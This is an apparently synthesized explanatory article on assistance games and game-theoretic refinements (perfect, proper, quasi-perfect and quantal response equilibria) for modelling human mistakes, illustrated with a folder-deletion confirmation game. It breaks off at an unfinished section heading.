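# How an AI assistant can stay helpful when people make mistakes or reason only a few steps ahead

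## The game between a person who knows the goal and an assistant that does not

An AI assistant acts on behalf of someone whose goal it must infer from what they say and do. A coding assistant might receive a one-line request, and a household robot might see someone reach for a cupboard. The assistant's designers must decide what kind of person it should expect. They could have it plan for a perfect user, who never makes mistakes and foresees how the assistant will interpret every word and gesture. That plan does at least as well as any other when the user is perfect, but it can do badly with a real user. For example, if someone asks the assistant to delete an old folder but types the wrong name, an assistant that expects perfection deletes the named folder at once. The seconds it saved on earlier, correct requests may not make up for the loss.

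### One payoff, one hidden goal

Researchers study this problem with a model called the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one payoff, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition on which later work builds. The game has these parts:

- a set of world states $S$ (which files exist, where the blocks stand);
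- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and another for the assistant, $A^R$;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, with the true goal $\theta$ visible only to the person;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

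Chance picks a starting state and a goal. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, collect the same reward and observe what the other did. In the version of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person moves first within each step, so the assistant can react to the action it has just seen. A strategy (the robotics papers say "policy") is a complete rule for choosing actions. The person's strategy $\pi^H$ can depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's strategy $\pi^R$ can depend only on what has happened in the open. The two together earn the expected total

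$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

The goal can be a single number or something as complex as a house. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game inside a version of the video game Minecraft, where $\theta$ is the house the person has in mind, out of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a closely related model in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player, which lets the model represent someone who chooses an action partly to teach the assistant.

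### What an action reveals

The assistant keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action it sees:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta).$$

A goal becomes more credible to the assistant the more likely someone with that goal would have been to do what the person just did.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small case in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. Suppose it knows that the person makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each when $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips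 when $\theta$ is above 2/3. If it sees two staples, it rules out every value above 1/3, and its average estimate of $\theta$ drops from 1/2 to 1/6. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 and the even split is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

What the robot infers depends on the rule it assumes the person follows. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows that the pavement is always allowed, and the person takes the pavement. If people who may use the grass pick either route at random, a robot that began with even odds should now give a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed. If people who may use the grass always do so, to show that it is allowed, then the same walk proves that the grass is off limits.

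The rule the robot assumes people follow can even prevent the person from correcting the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with an example in which two toy blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side; the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the other shape and assumes that people build as if they were alone. If the person places a block at the side, the robot calculates that someone building the other shape would do that half the time. This doubles the odds of the right shape, but its probability stays below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side. Either way they build the wrong shape, even if the robot assumes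 the person is more rational.

### Why shared interests are not enough

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. The equilibrium is strict if any player who switched strategies alone would do worse. In a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff, the pair of strategies with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the payoff further by switching.

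Two players who want the same thing still have a problem to solve, because each one's best choice depends on what the other does. In the office supplies example, someone who cares only about their own two items makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 more of each. If a person with $\theta = 0.49$ faces that robot, making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 46.92, while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The person does better by giving up a little immediate value to send a clearer message, but the robot's assumption about how the person chooses is then wrong. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot expects this.

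Calculating the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program both players with matching strategies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty in terms of language: the two players begin without a common code. Each of the person's actions must both earn reward and convey information, and an action that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

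One practical way to remove the circularity is to fix a model of the person and compute the assistant's best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues do this, and they stress that the model has to be accurate, because an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do poorly with them. The designer therefore still faces the original question of what to expect of people.

### The confirmation game

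A much smaller game is enough to compare the possible answers. A person asks an assistant to delete a folder. The person is either Careful, and checks the name before sending the request, or Careless, and sends the wrong name without checking. The assistant either Acts at once or Asks first, showing what it is about to delete. The request looks the same in both cases, so the assistant has to choose without knowing whether the person checked the name. Both players receive the same payoff, shown in the table. The numbers are invented, and they already account for the hidden goal, which is the folder the person wants to delete.

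| | Assistant Acts | Assistant Asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Person is Careful** | 10 | 8 |
| **Person is Careless** | −20 | 7 |

The payoff is 10 when the request is correct and the assistant carries it out without asking. A needless question lowers the payoff to 8. When the person has been Careless, asking exposes the error, and the payoff is 7 because fixing it takes extra effort. If the assistant acts at once instead, it destroys the wrong folder.

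Careful and Act is the only Nash equilibrium, even if the players can randomise, and it is strict. Careful is better for the person whatever the assistant does. If the assistant acts, the person gets 10 by being careful and −20 by being careless. If the assistant asks, being careful is better by one point. When the person is careful, the assistant gets 10 by acting and 8 by asking, so Act is its only best response. The assistant would do better to ask if the person were careless.

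So the theory of perfect players unambiguously favors acting. It doesn't account for the lopsided payoffs in the table, where asking loses 2 points if the person was Careful and saves 27 if not.

The 7 is probably too high, because it assumes that a question reliably catches the error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in which a programming assistant asks permission to run a command. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts. Still, someone who is careless with a request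 may well be careless with the question that follows, in which case the table overstates how well Ask does.

### Slips, noisy judgement and reasoning that stops too early

"Careless" covers several different failings, and an assistant that expects the wrong one can draw the wrong conclusion about the goal.

The psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 cases. In one example from his *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the more familiar route and arrives home without any fish. Norman excludes errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* recounts that another psychologist, James Reason, called such errors "mistakes". A person who makes a mistake does what they meant to do, but has chosen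 the wrong aim or the wrong means. In the confirmation game, someone who slips intends to check the folder's name but hits "send" first.

Noisy judgement causes errors in the choice itself. The person weighs the options and usually picks the better one, but sometimes overrates the worse one, for instance by deciding that this particular name isn't worth checking.

Reasoning that stops too early is another kind of mistake. The person may carry out each step perfectly and judge well as far as they have looked, but they haven't looked far enough. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, give the example of people who lock themselves out because they didn't think about their keys before leaving. The user in the confirmation game makes this mistake if they don't consider what the assistant will do with a wrong name.

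Alanqary and colleagues also tested whether the distinction matters for working out someone's goal. They showed people animations of a character in a maze who wants one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors that open with single-use keys. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first door towards the red gem without collecting the two other keys within reach, and gets stuck at the next door. The 18 participants included in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the character would never reach it. A model that allowed only for noisy choice switched its prediction to the yellow gem, the only one the character could now reach without a key, so an assistant using that model would fetch the wrong gem. The model assumes that the character has already worked out where every path leads, so it treats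 deliberately walking into a dead end as very unlikely.

Across all 16 animations, the judgements of a model with both short-sighted plans and slips correlated with people's at 0.87, a higher correlation than any rival model achieved. But the models without short-sighted planning did slightly better on the animations that contained only false steps. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), on which this work builds, describes the contrast as one between noisily rational actors and planners who limit how much they plan.

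Real people combine these failings and have others. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses 144 sessions in which people talked aloud while playing *ARC-AGI-3*, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The players made planning and execution errors, but they also settled on 15 false conclusions about how a game worked, 11 of which they later corrected. A false belief about the rules is a different kind of error from a slip, noise or a plan cut short, so some designers combine several assumptions about human behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a robot that expects people to follow habit part of the time and to choose noisily otherwise. The robot does not assume that people have the correct beliefs about each other that an equilibrium would need.

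### Four views of what to expect

The main approaches differ in which of these failings they model. The one closest to classical game theory computes the best joint plan and then checks that it survives trembles, which are small probabilities that a player takes an action by mistake. In quantal response models, which come from economics, people choose noisily but are more likely to choose an action the better it is. In level-k models, each person reasons a limited number of steps and best-responds to someone who reasons one step fewer. The last approach trains the assistant with many imperfect partners, without an explicit theory of the person, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to people.

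## Choosing the best joint plan and guarding against slips

The case for starting with the best joint plan is strong. The person and the assistant share the same payoff, so the assistant has no opponent to guard against. If the person plays their part, no other pair of strategies can achieve a higher payoff. Each action can also convey a lot under such a plan. For example, the robot can infer from a single walk along the pavement that the grass is off limits. Designers can compute the best plan without any data on how users err, and publishing it gives users something definite to learn.

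Allowing for small mistakes can help players find the best plan. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two actions per player in which gradient descent, a standard learning method, often stalls at a poor equilibrium because one player is indifferent between actions there. Requiring players to choose every action with a probability of at least 1% made the method converge to the best outcome.

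Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, provide similar evidence. Poker programs often re-solve only the part of the game they have reached, using a smaller auxiliary game. This auxiliary game can have infinitely many equilibria that look equally good there but perform differently in the full game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, required the opponent to enter every position with some small probability. In some tests this more than halved what a perfect opponent could win from the program. An assistant's designers face a related risk if they plan with a simplified model that omits situations that later occur.

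### Learning a joint plan through repeated play

A joint plan is of little use if the person doesn't know their half of it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that two players can learn a good plan as they go, without one designer programming both. Their version of the assistance game has $T$ rounds, and the goal can change in each one. In every round, the person takes one action, the assistant responds, and both see a reward between 0 and 1.

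A joint plan here consists of two lookup tables. One maps each goal to an action by the person, and the other maps each of those actions to a response by the assistant. With $N$ goals, $M_H$ actions for the person and $M_A$ for the assistant, there are $M_H^N M_A^{M_H}$ plans. Ten goals and five actions each give about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by "assistance regret".

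$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi^H,\pi^R;\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi^H_t,\pi^R_t;\theta_t).$$

The first sum is what the best single plan, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. The factor $\alpha$ is $1-1/e$, about 0.63. With the paper's algorithms, regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round from 63% of the best plan's earnings shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

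An assistant's strategy is like a menu in which each item pairs an action by the person with the assistant's response. The person picks the best item for the current goal. A new item adds less when the menu is already long, and efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee a share of $1-1/e$, which is the 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every assistance game unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. This limit applies to large, hard games. The confirmation game has only four entries, so anyone can solve it exactly by comparing them.

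The person has to do a lot of work for this guarantee. In every round, they must feed all their past goals into an algorithm that computes a complete joint plan, then play their half of it even if the assistant hasn't caught up. They must also change plans rarely, because the assistant has to relearn its responses after each change. In a faster variant, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds, but the two players must agree beforehand on a codebook, which the person uses to announce each new plan by spelling out its code in actions.

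The assistant's half is simpler. It runs a separate learning routine for each action the person might take, and needs only its own list of options and the reward. Even assuming it gets the reward is optimistic, since real users seldom tell an assistant exactly how well it did. The theorem shows what two well-designed programs can achieve together, but it doesn't establish how much reward they would get if the person followed some other rule.

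### Perfect equilibrium

The best-known equilibrium refinement that deals directly with slips is trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). Since 1965, he had used the word "perfect" for a condition meant to exclude unreasonable behavior in parts of a game that the players never reach. By 1975 he had found that this condition did not remove all the difficulties, and he called his earlier use of the word "premature".

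The newer definition has three steps:

1. Give every action of every player a positive probability.
2. Require that any action that is not a best response has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Strategies that meet both conditions form an $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibrium.
3. Let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Strategies that a sequence of $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibria approaches form a perfect equilibrium.

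Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, and every perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

A variant of the confirmation game shows what the definition excludes. Suppose that asking is free, so that Careful and Ask pays 10 instead of 8. Act and Ask now do equally well with a careful person, and each is part of a Nash equilibrium. If the person is Careless with probability $\varepsilon$, the assistant can expect

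$$\text{Act: } 10(1-\varepsilon) - 20\varepsilon = 10 - 30\varepsilon, \qquad \text{Ask: } 10(1-\varepsilon) + 7\varepsilon = 10 - 3\varepsilon.$$

Ask is better for every positive $\varepsilon$, so Act is not part of any perfect equilibrium. Ask weakly dominates Act, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Anagnostides and colleagues cite Eric van Damme's result that a two-player Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A computer can easily check this condition. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that with three players, such as two people who share an assistant, checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect can be intractable, even if all three receive the same payoff.

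In the original game a needless question lowers the payoff by 2 points, so Ask yields $8 - \varepsilon$ and Act yields $10 - 30\varepsilon$. Act is better when $2 > 29\varepsilon$, so the chance of carelessness must be below 2/29, or about 7%. The definition considers only what happens as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so Careful and Act is a perfect equilibrium. It also passes every other refinement discussed below, because it is strict. A player who switches strategies loses a definite amount when nobody errs, and therefore still loses something when errors are rare enough.

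But the assistant's real users may not be that careful. If 10% of requests are careless, Act averages 7 and Ask averages 7.9. If 20% are careless, the averages are 4 and 7.8.

### Proper equilibrium

*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) tries to fix a problem with perfect equilibrium, which doesn't specify which mistakes are more likely. Its example is a game where both players always get the same payoff. The game has a good equilibrium and a pointless one, which perfection rules out. If each player gets an additional, very bad action, the pointless equilibrium becomes perfect, because each player can now fear that the other will slip into the very bad action as often as into the good one, and the pointless action is the safer reply.

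Myerson's remedy, proper equilibrium, assumes that costlier mistakes are much rarer. The formal condition in Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, compares the strategies of one player in pairs. Let $u(s)$ be the expected payoff of strategy $s$ and $\lambda(s)$ its probability. In an $\varepsilon$-proper equilibrium every strategy has positive probability, and

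$$u(s) < u(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda(s) \le \varepsilon\,\lambda(s').$$

A proper equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-proper equilibria as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. For instance, the best action might have probability close to 1, the next best about $\varepsilon$ and the worst about $\varepsilon^2$. In Myerson's example, slips into the very bad action are so rare that only the good equilibrium is proper. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, but some perfect equilibria are not proper.

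This assumption about people can lead an assistant to choose the more dangerous plan, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose the person can be Precise, make a Typo that leaves the target recognisable, or name the Wrong target. Under plan A, the assistant repairs typos quickly and never pauses. Under plan B, it takes a little longer over typos but makes a backup first.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
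| **Precise** | 10 | 10 |
| **Typo** | 9 | 8 |
| **Wrong target** | −20 | 0 |

The person does best by choosing Precise under either plan, and both plans then earn 10. Neither plan weakly dominates the other, so both are part of perfect equilibria. If $t$ is the probability of a typo and $w$ the probability of a wrong target, plan A earns $t - 20w$ more than plan B. Plan A is better only if typos are more than 20 times as common as wrong targets.

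Proper equilibrium requires wrong targets to be much rarer than typos, $w \le \varepsilon t$, because a wrong target lowers the payoff more than a typo under both plans. Once $\varepsilon$ is below 1/20, plan A is strictly better, and it is the only plan that remains in the limit. The assistant ends up without a backup because the theory assumes that wrong targets are vanishingly rare compared with typos. If 4% of real requests contain typos and 1% name the wrong target, plan A averages a payoff of 9.66 and plan B averages 9.82.

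*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects in its abstract that Myerson's story gives "no justification" for making severe mistakes so much rarer. The objection is especially strong for slips in Norman's sense. People may check more carefully when they know a request is risky, but once they mistype a folder's name, the folder they hit depends on spelling, and the one with the similar name may be the most important.

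Computing time is a weaker objection, because Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium in a game with several moves is no harder, in complexity-theory terms, than finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Messages that a flawless person would never send

In most assistance, the person and the assistant each make more than one move. Suppose the assistant has begun to delete the folder and the person can still send "stop". If they send it, the assistant can heed the message or finish the job. Heeding it lowers the payoff from 10 to 8 if the person was careful and sent "stop" by accident, since they have to ask again. It raises the payoff from −20 to 7 if the person was careless and has noticed the error.

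In one equilibrium, the person is careful and never sends "stop". The assistant's reaction to "stop" then doesn't affect the payoff, so any reaction is a best response, including ignoring the message.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson addressed such cases in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Whenever a player must choose without knowing everything that has happened, the player assigns a probability to each possible history. The definition then imposes two conditions:

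- From every such point on, each player's strategy must be the best one given those beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- The beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small positive probability.

Let $q$ be the assistant's probability that the sender of "stop" was careless. Heeding the message gains $27q - 2(1-q)$ on average, so the assistant should heed it when $q$ is above 2/29, the same threshold as before. But sequential equilibrium doesn't determine $q$. If carelessness has probability $\varepsilon$ and accidental stops have probability $\varepsilon^2$, then $q$ approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, and the assistant should stop. If the two probabilities are swapped, $q$ approaches 0 and it should keep deleting.

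Myerson's condition, applied to complete plans for the whole game, settles the question but gives the worse answer. A careful person who sends "stop" by accident gets at least 8 whatever the assistant does, while a careless person who sends it gets at most 7. A "stop" from a careless person therefore becomes vanishingly rare compared with an accidental one from a careful person. In the only proper equilibrium, the assistant ignores the message and finishes deleting the folder.

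Selten's trembles can also apply separately to each move, which gives what game theorists call extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Players then also worry about their own future slips, which can lead to strange results. In a voting game constructed by Jean-François Mertens, two people elect one of them to do an effortless task, and both receive 1 if it is done correctly. Voting for oneself and then doing the task correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Yet in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium, at least one player thinks they are at least as likely to slip as the other and votes for the other. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that this form of perfection no longer excludes weakly dominated strategies.

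Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) fixes this. At each decision, players allow for past mistakes by anyone and future mistakes by others, but assume that they will carry out their own remaining moves as planned. Formally, every action again has positive probability. An action may have probability $\varepsilon$ or more only if every plan that starts with it and continues only with actions that also meet this threshold is optimal against the other player's trembling strategy. The equilibrium is the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

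Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also sequential, and every proper equilibrium in complete plans corresponds to a quasi-perfect one. Perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium differ only with special payoffs, such as exact ties. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* shows that the three coincide in generic games, meaning for almost all payoffs.

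### When only one player slips

The definitions so far let both players tremble. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) consider a machine that never errs and an opponent who might, a case that seems closer to that of an assistant and its user. Their one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, of strategy pairs in which the opponent's strategy meets van Damme's condition for $\varepsilon$ and the machine plays an exact best response to it.

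The equilibrium is easier to compute when only one side can tremble. In standard test games, Farina and Sandholm found one-sided quasi-perfect strategies about four to five times as fast as ordinary ones. They also solved a poker endgame with more than 21 million final positions, although finding refined strategies still took 10 to 100 times as long as finding unrefined ones.

To see whether the extra work is worthwhile, Farina and Sandholm tested the strategies against imperfect opponents, which they took from successive stages of a program that learns by playing itself. The refined strategies usually earned more than unrefined Nash strategies, with exceptions including some opponents in Liar's dice. None of the opponents were people, and they call their analysis a "first smoke test".

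They designed the concept for zero-sum games and warn against using it elsewhere. One of their examples, adapted to a shared payoff, shows how it can fail for an assistant. The assistant can do a job unaided, for a payoff of 0, or ask the person a question, for a payoff of 1 if the answer is useful and −1 if it is useless. An assistant that expects a useless answer never asks, and because the concept assumes the assistant never slips, it never asks by mistake either. The definition therefore does not require the person to plan a useful answer, so never asking is a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium. If the assistant also slipped, it would sometimes ask, and a useful answer would become the person's only best response. A designer who starts from the best joint plan avoids this particular problem, because that plan earns 1.

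Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that even allowing trembles by only one player assumes too many mistakes. If an opponent has made one surprising move, the player has evidence of only that move. Observable perfect equilibrium therefore requires only that the opponent's total probability of making the observed move be at least $\varepsilon$. The opponent otherwise plays as rationally as possible, and $\varepsilon$ again goes to zero.

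Ganzfried illustrates the idea with a tiny poker game. One player holds a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and can bet 0, 1 or 2. Betting 1 is always a mistake. After seeing it, the other player can call with any probability between 1/2 and 2/3 and still be in equilibrium, and none of the older refinements Ganzfried examines narrows this range. Observable perfect equilibrium selects 5/9. If $\alpha$ is the probability of a call, betting 1 reduces the first player's expected payoff by $2/3 - \alpha$ with a winning hand and $2\alpha - 1$ with a losing one. A rational opponent who has to make this mistake with one of the hands will choose the hand with the smaller reduction. The caller wants that smaller reduction to be as large as possible, so the best $\alpha$ is the one that makes the two reductions equal.

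This reasoning suits a contest, where a player wants the other's mistakes to be harmful to them, but an assistant wants to limit the harm from a person's mistakes. The assumption that the other player is otherwise rational also causes a problem in the "stop" example. An assistant that reasoned this way would conclude that a careful person sent "stop" by accident, because that is the least harmful mistake that explains the message, and it would finish the deletion.

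### One slip, or a careless person

A tremble is an isolated event, so the other player can't use it to predict what the person will do next. In *A Theory of “Interspection” in Games*, Panov (2014) instead assumes that nobody trembles and that a bad move is evidence that the player reasons less deeply.

Panov applies this to a game from one of Myerson's books. The first player can end the game at once, taking 2 and leaving the second player 0, or pass the move. The second player can then stop, which gives the first player 2 and the second player 7, or continue. If the game continues, both choose once more without seeing each other's choice. The second player has one option that is always better. If the second player chooses it, the first player gets 1 and the second player 8 when the first plays safe, and they get 0 and 1 respectively when the first gambles. Gambling would give the first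 player 9 if the second player chose the worse option.

If the game continued, two perfect reasoners would end up with 1 for the first player and 8 for the second, so the first player should take the 2 immediately. If the first player passes anyway and the second reads this as a slip, the second should continue, expecting the first to play safe and leave them with 8. Panov's second player instead reasons that passing and then playing safe gives the first player at most 2 and possibly only 1, so even someone who thinks just one step ahead would not do it. A first player who passes is probably hoping for the 9, so the second player should stop and take 7.

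An assistant that serves many people faces a similar question about its users. Suppose one user in ten sends careless requests half the time and everyone else is always careful. The average rate of careless requests is 5%, below the threshold of 2/29, so an assistant that treats every error as an isolated slip will keep acting at once. But after a single careless request, it can be sure the user is one of the careless ones. On that user's next request, Act yields an average of −5 and Ask an average of 7.5.

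### Mistakes at the rate people make them

The algorithms that Anagnostides and colleagues use show why refinements can lead to bad choices with real users. They write each payoff as a polynomial in $\varepsilon$ and compare the constant terms first, using the coefficients of $\varepsilon$ only to break ties. In the confirmation game, Act has $10 - 30\varepsilon$ and Ask has $8 - \varepsilon$, so Act is chosen because 10 is greater than 8. Mistakes affected the choice when asking didn't lower the payoff, and again between plans A and B, only because the payoffs without mistakes were tied. Refinements therefore can't be used to weigh a small daily saving against a rare loss, which an assistant has to do.

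The simplest repair is to stop $\varepsilon$ at the error rate that users have and choose the best response to that. If $c$ is the cost of a needless question and $s$ is what a question saves when the person has made an error, the assistant should ask whenever the error rate exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+s}.$$

In the confirmation game the threshold is $2/(2+27)$, or about 6.9%. If the wrong folder held the only copy of someone's work and $s$ were 270, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. The threshold rises if people answer questions carelessly. If a question caught only 13.6% of errors, the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, and a missed error still led to −20, $s$ would shrink to about 3.7. The assistant should then act at once unless more than about 35% of requests were careless.

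The classical approach loses one of its main advantages when it uses real error rates, because designers then need data about people. They also need separate rates for different mistakes. The choice between plans A and B depends on the ratio of wrong targets to typos, and the response to "stop" depends on how often people send it by accident. These rates may also change with the stakes, because people who know that the assistant acts at once have more reason to check. Quantal response models account for this by treating more serious mistakes as less likely, without assuming that they almost never happen.

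## Expecting mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

The idea that errors depend on what is at stake comes from experiments on perception. Someone who has to say which of two lights is brighter rarely errs when one is much brighter, but does little better than guessing when the two are nearly equal. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe how economists applied this observation to choices, replacing brightness with expected payoff. The person estimates what each action is worth, gets each estimate slightly wrong, and picks the action with the highest estimate. They usually still pick the better of two actions when it is worth 30 points more, but often pick the worse one when the difference is only one point.

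### The logit formula

Most applications assume that the misjudgements of different actions are independent and follow the same distribution, usually one called the extreme value distribution. If $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, the probability of choosing it is then

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, u(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda\, u(a'))}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the precision. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they become almost certain to choose the best action. With two actions, the probability of choosing the worse one depends only on the precision and the gap between their payoffs, and equals $1/(1+\exp(\lambda \times \text{gap}))$. At a precision of 0.1, a person chooses the worse action about 4.7% of the time when the gap is 30 points and about 47.5% of the time when it is one point.

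The random term can represent a person's mistakes, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that it can also represent things the person cares about that the modeller left out. The formula is the same either way, but an assistant should treat the two cases differently. Someone who picks the apparently worse option by mistake would probably welcome a correction, but someone who picks it for a reason the designer didn't think of wouldn't.

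### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the payoff of each action depends on what the other players do, and they err too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, dealt with this by looking for choice probabilities that reproduce themselves. Start with a guess at how often each player takes each action, work out everyone's expected payoffs from it, and put those payoffs into the formula. If the formula returns the probabilities you started with, they form a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In symbols, with $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s probabilities and $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's,

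$$\sigma_i = P_i\big(u_i(\sigma_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point, and McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one exists. The players in it choose imperfectly but have correct beliefs about how often everyone errs. That is a demanding assumption for players who can't reliably pick the better of two options.

Players in a QRE keep making mistakes and respond to each other's, whereas in a refinement the mistakes vanish in the limit and leave a Nash equilibrium. A QRE can therefore be quite different from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim compensation, both receive the lower of the two claims, and whoever claimed less also gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each person gets more by slightly undercutting the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest possible claim. Goeree and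 colleagues note that for some versions of the game the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the high end. If the bonus is small, undercutting gains little, so people often fail to do it, which makes a high claim a reasonable reply.

Logit QRE converge to Nash equilibria only in the limit, as the precision grows without bound. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games, increasing the precision in this way selects one Nash equilibrium.

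### The "Boltzmann-rational" person in robotics

Roboticists use the same formula to work out what someone wants. They call a person who follows it "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, and usually write the precision as $\beta$. A person with goal $\theta$ in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi^H(a \mid s;\theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))},$$

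where $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$. The assistant puts this into Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal. A common version, which Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviews, applies the formula to whole paths, so that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its value. *EvoQRE* (2026) keeps the equilibrium as well, and simulates road traffic in which every driver chooses noisily given the noisy choices of the rest. But a robot can also use the formula without any equilibrium, by assuming that the person acts as if alone.

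Suppose a robot sees someone step to the left. Stepping left is one point better than stepping right if the person is going to the kitchen, and one point worse if they are going to the garden. The robot starts with even odds. After seeing the step, it gives the kitchen a probability of 73% with $\beta = 1$, 99.3% with $\beta = 5$, and only 52% with $\beta = 0.1$. The precision $\beta$ determines how much the robot learns from each action. If it is set too high, the robot becomes nearly certain after one careless step, and if it is too low, the robot stays undecided long after a human observer would have understood.

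Precision also has units, because the formula multiplies it by a payoff. A $\beta$ of 1 with rewards in dollars describes the same person as a $\beta$ of 0.01 with rewards in cents. If a designer converts the rewards from dollars to cents without changing $\beta$, the modeled person becomes a hundred times as precise. For the same reason, a precision estimated in one task doesn't carry over to another unless both measure reward on the same scale.

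Bergerson also warns that noise alone can't represent systematic errors, as the locked-door maze of Alanqary and colleagues showed for short-sighted plans.

### The confirmation game with a noisy person

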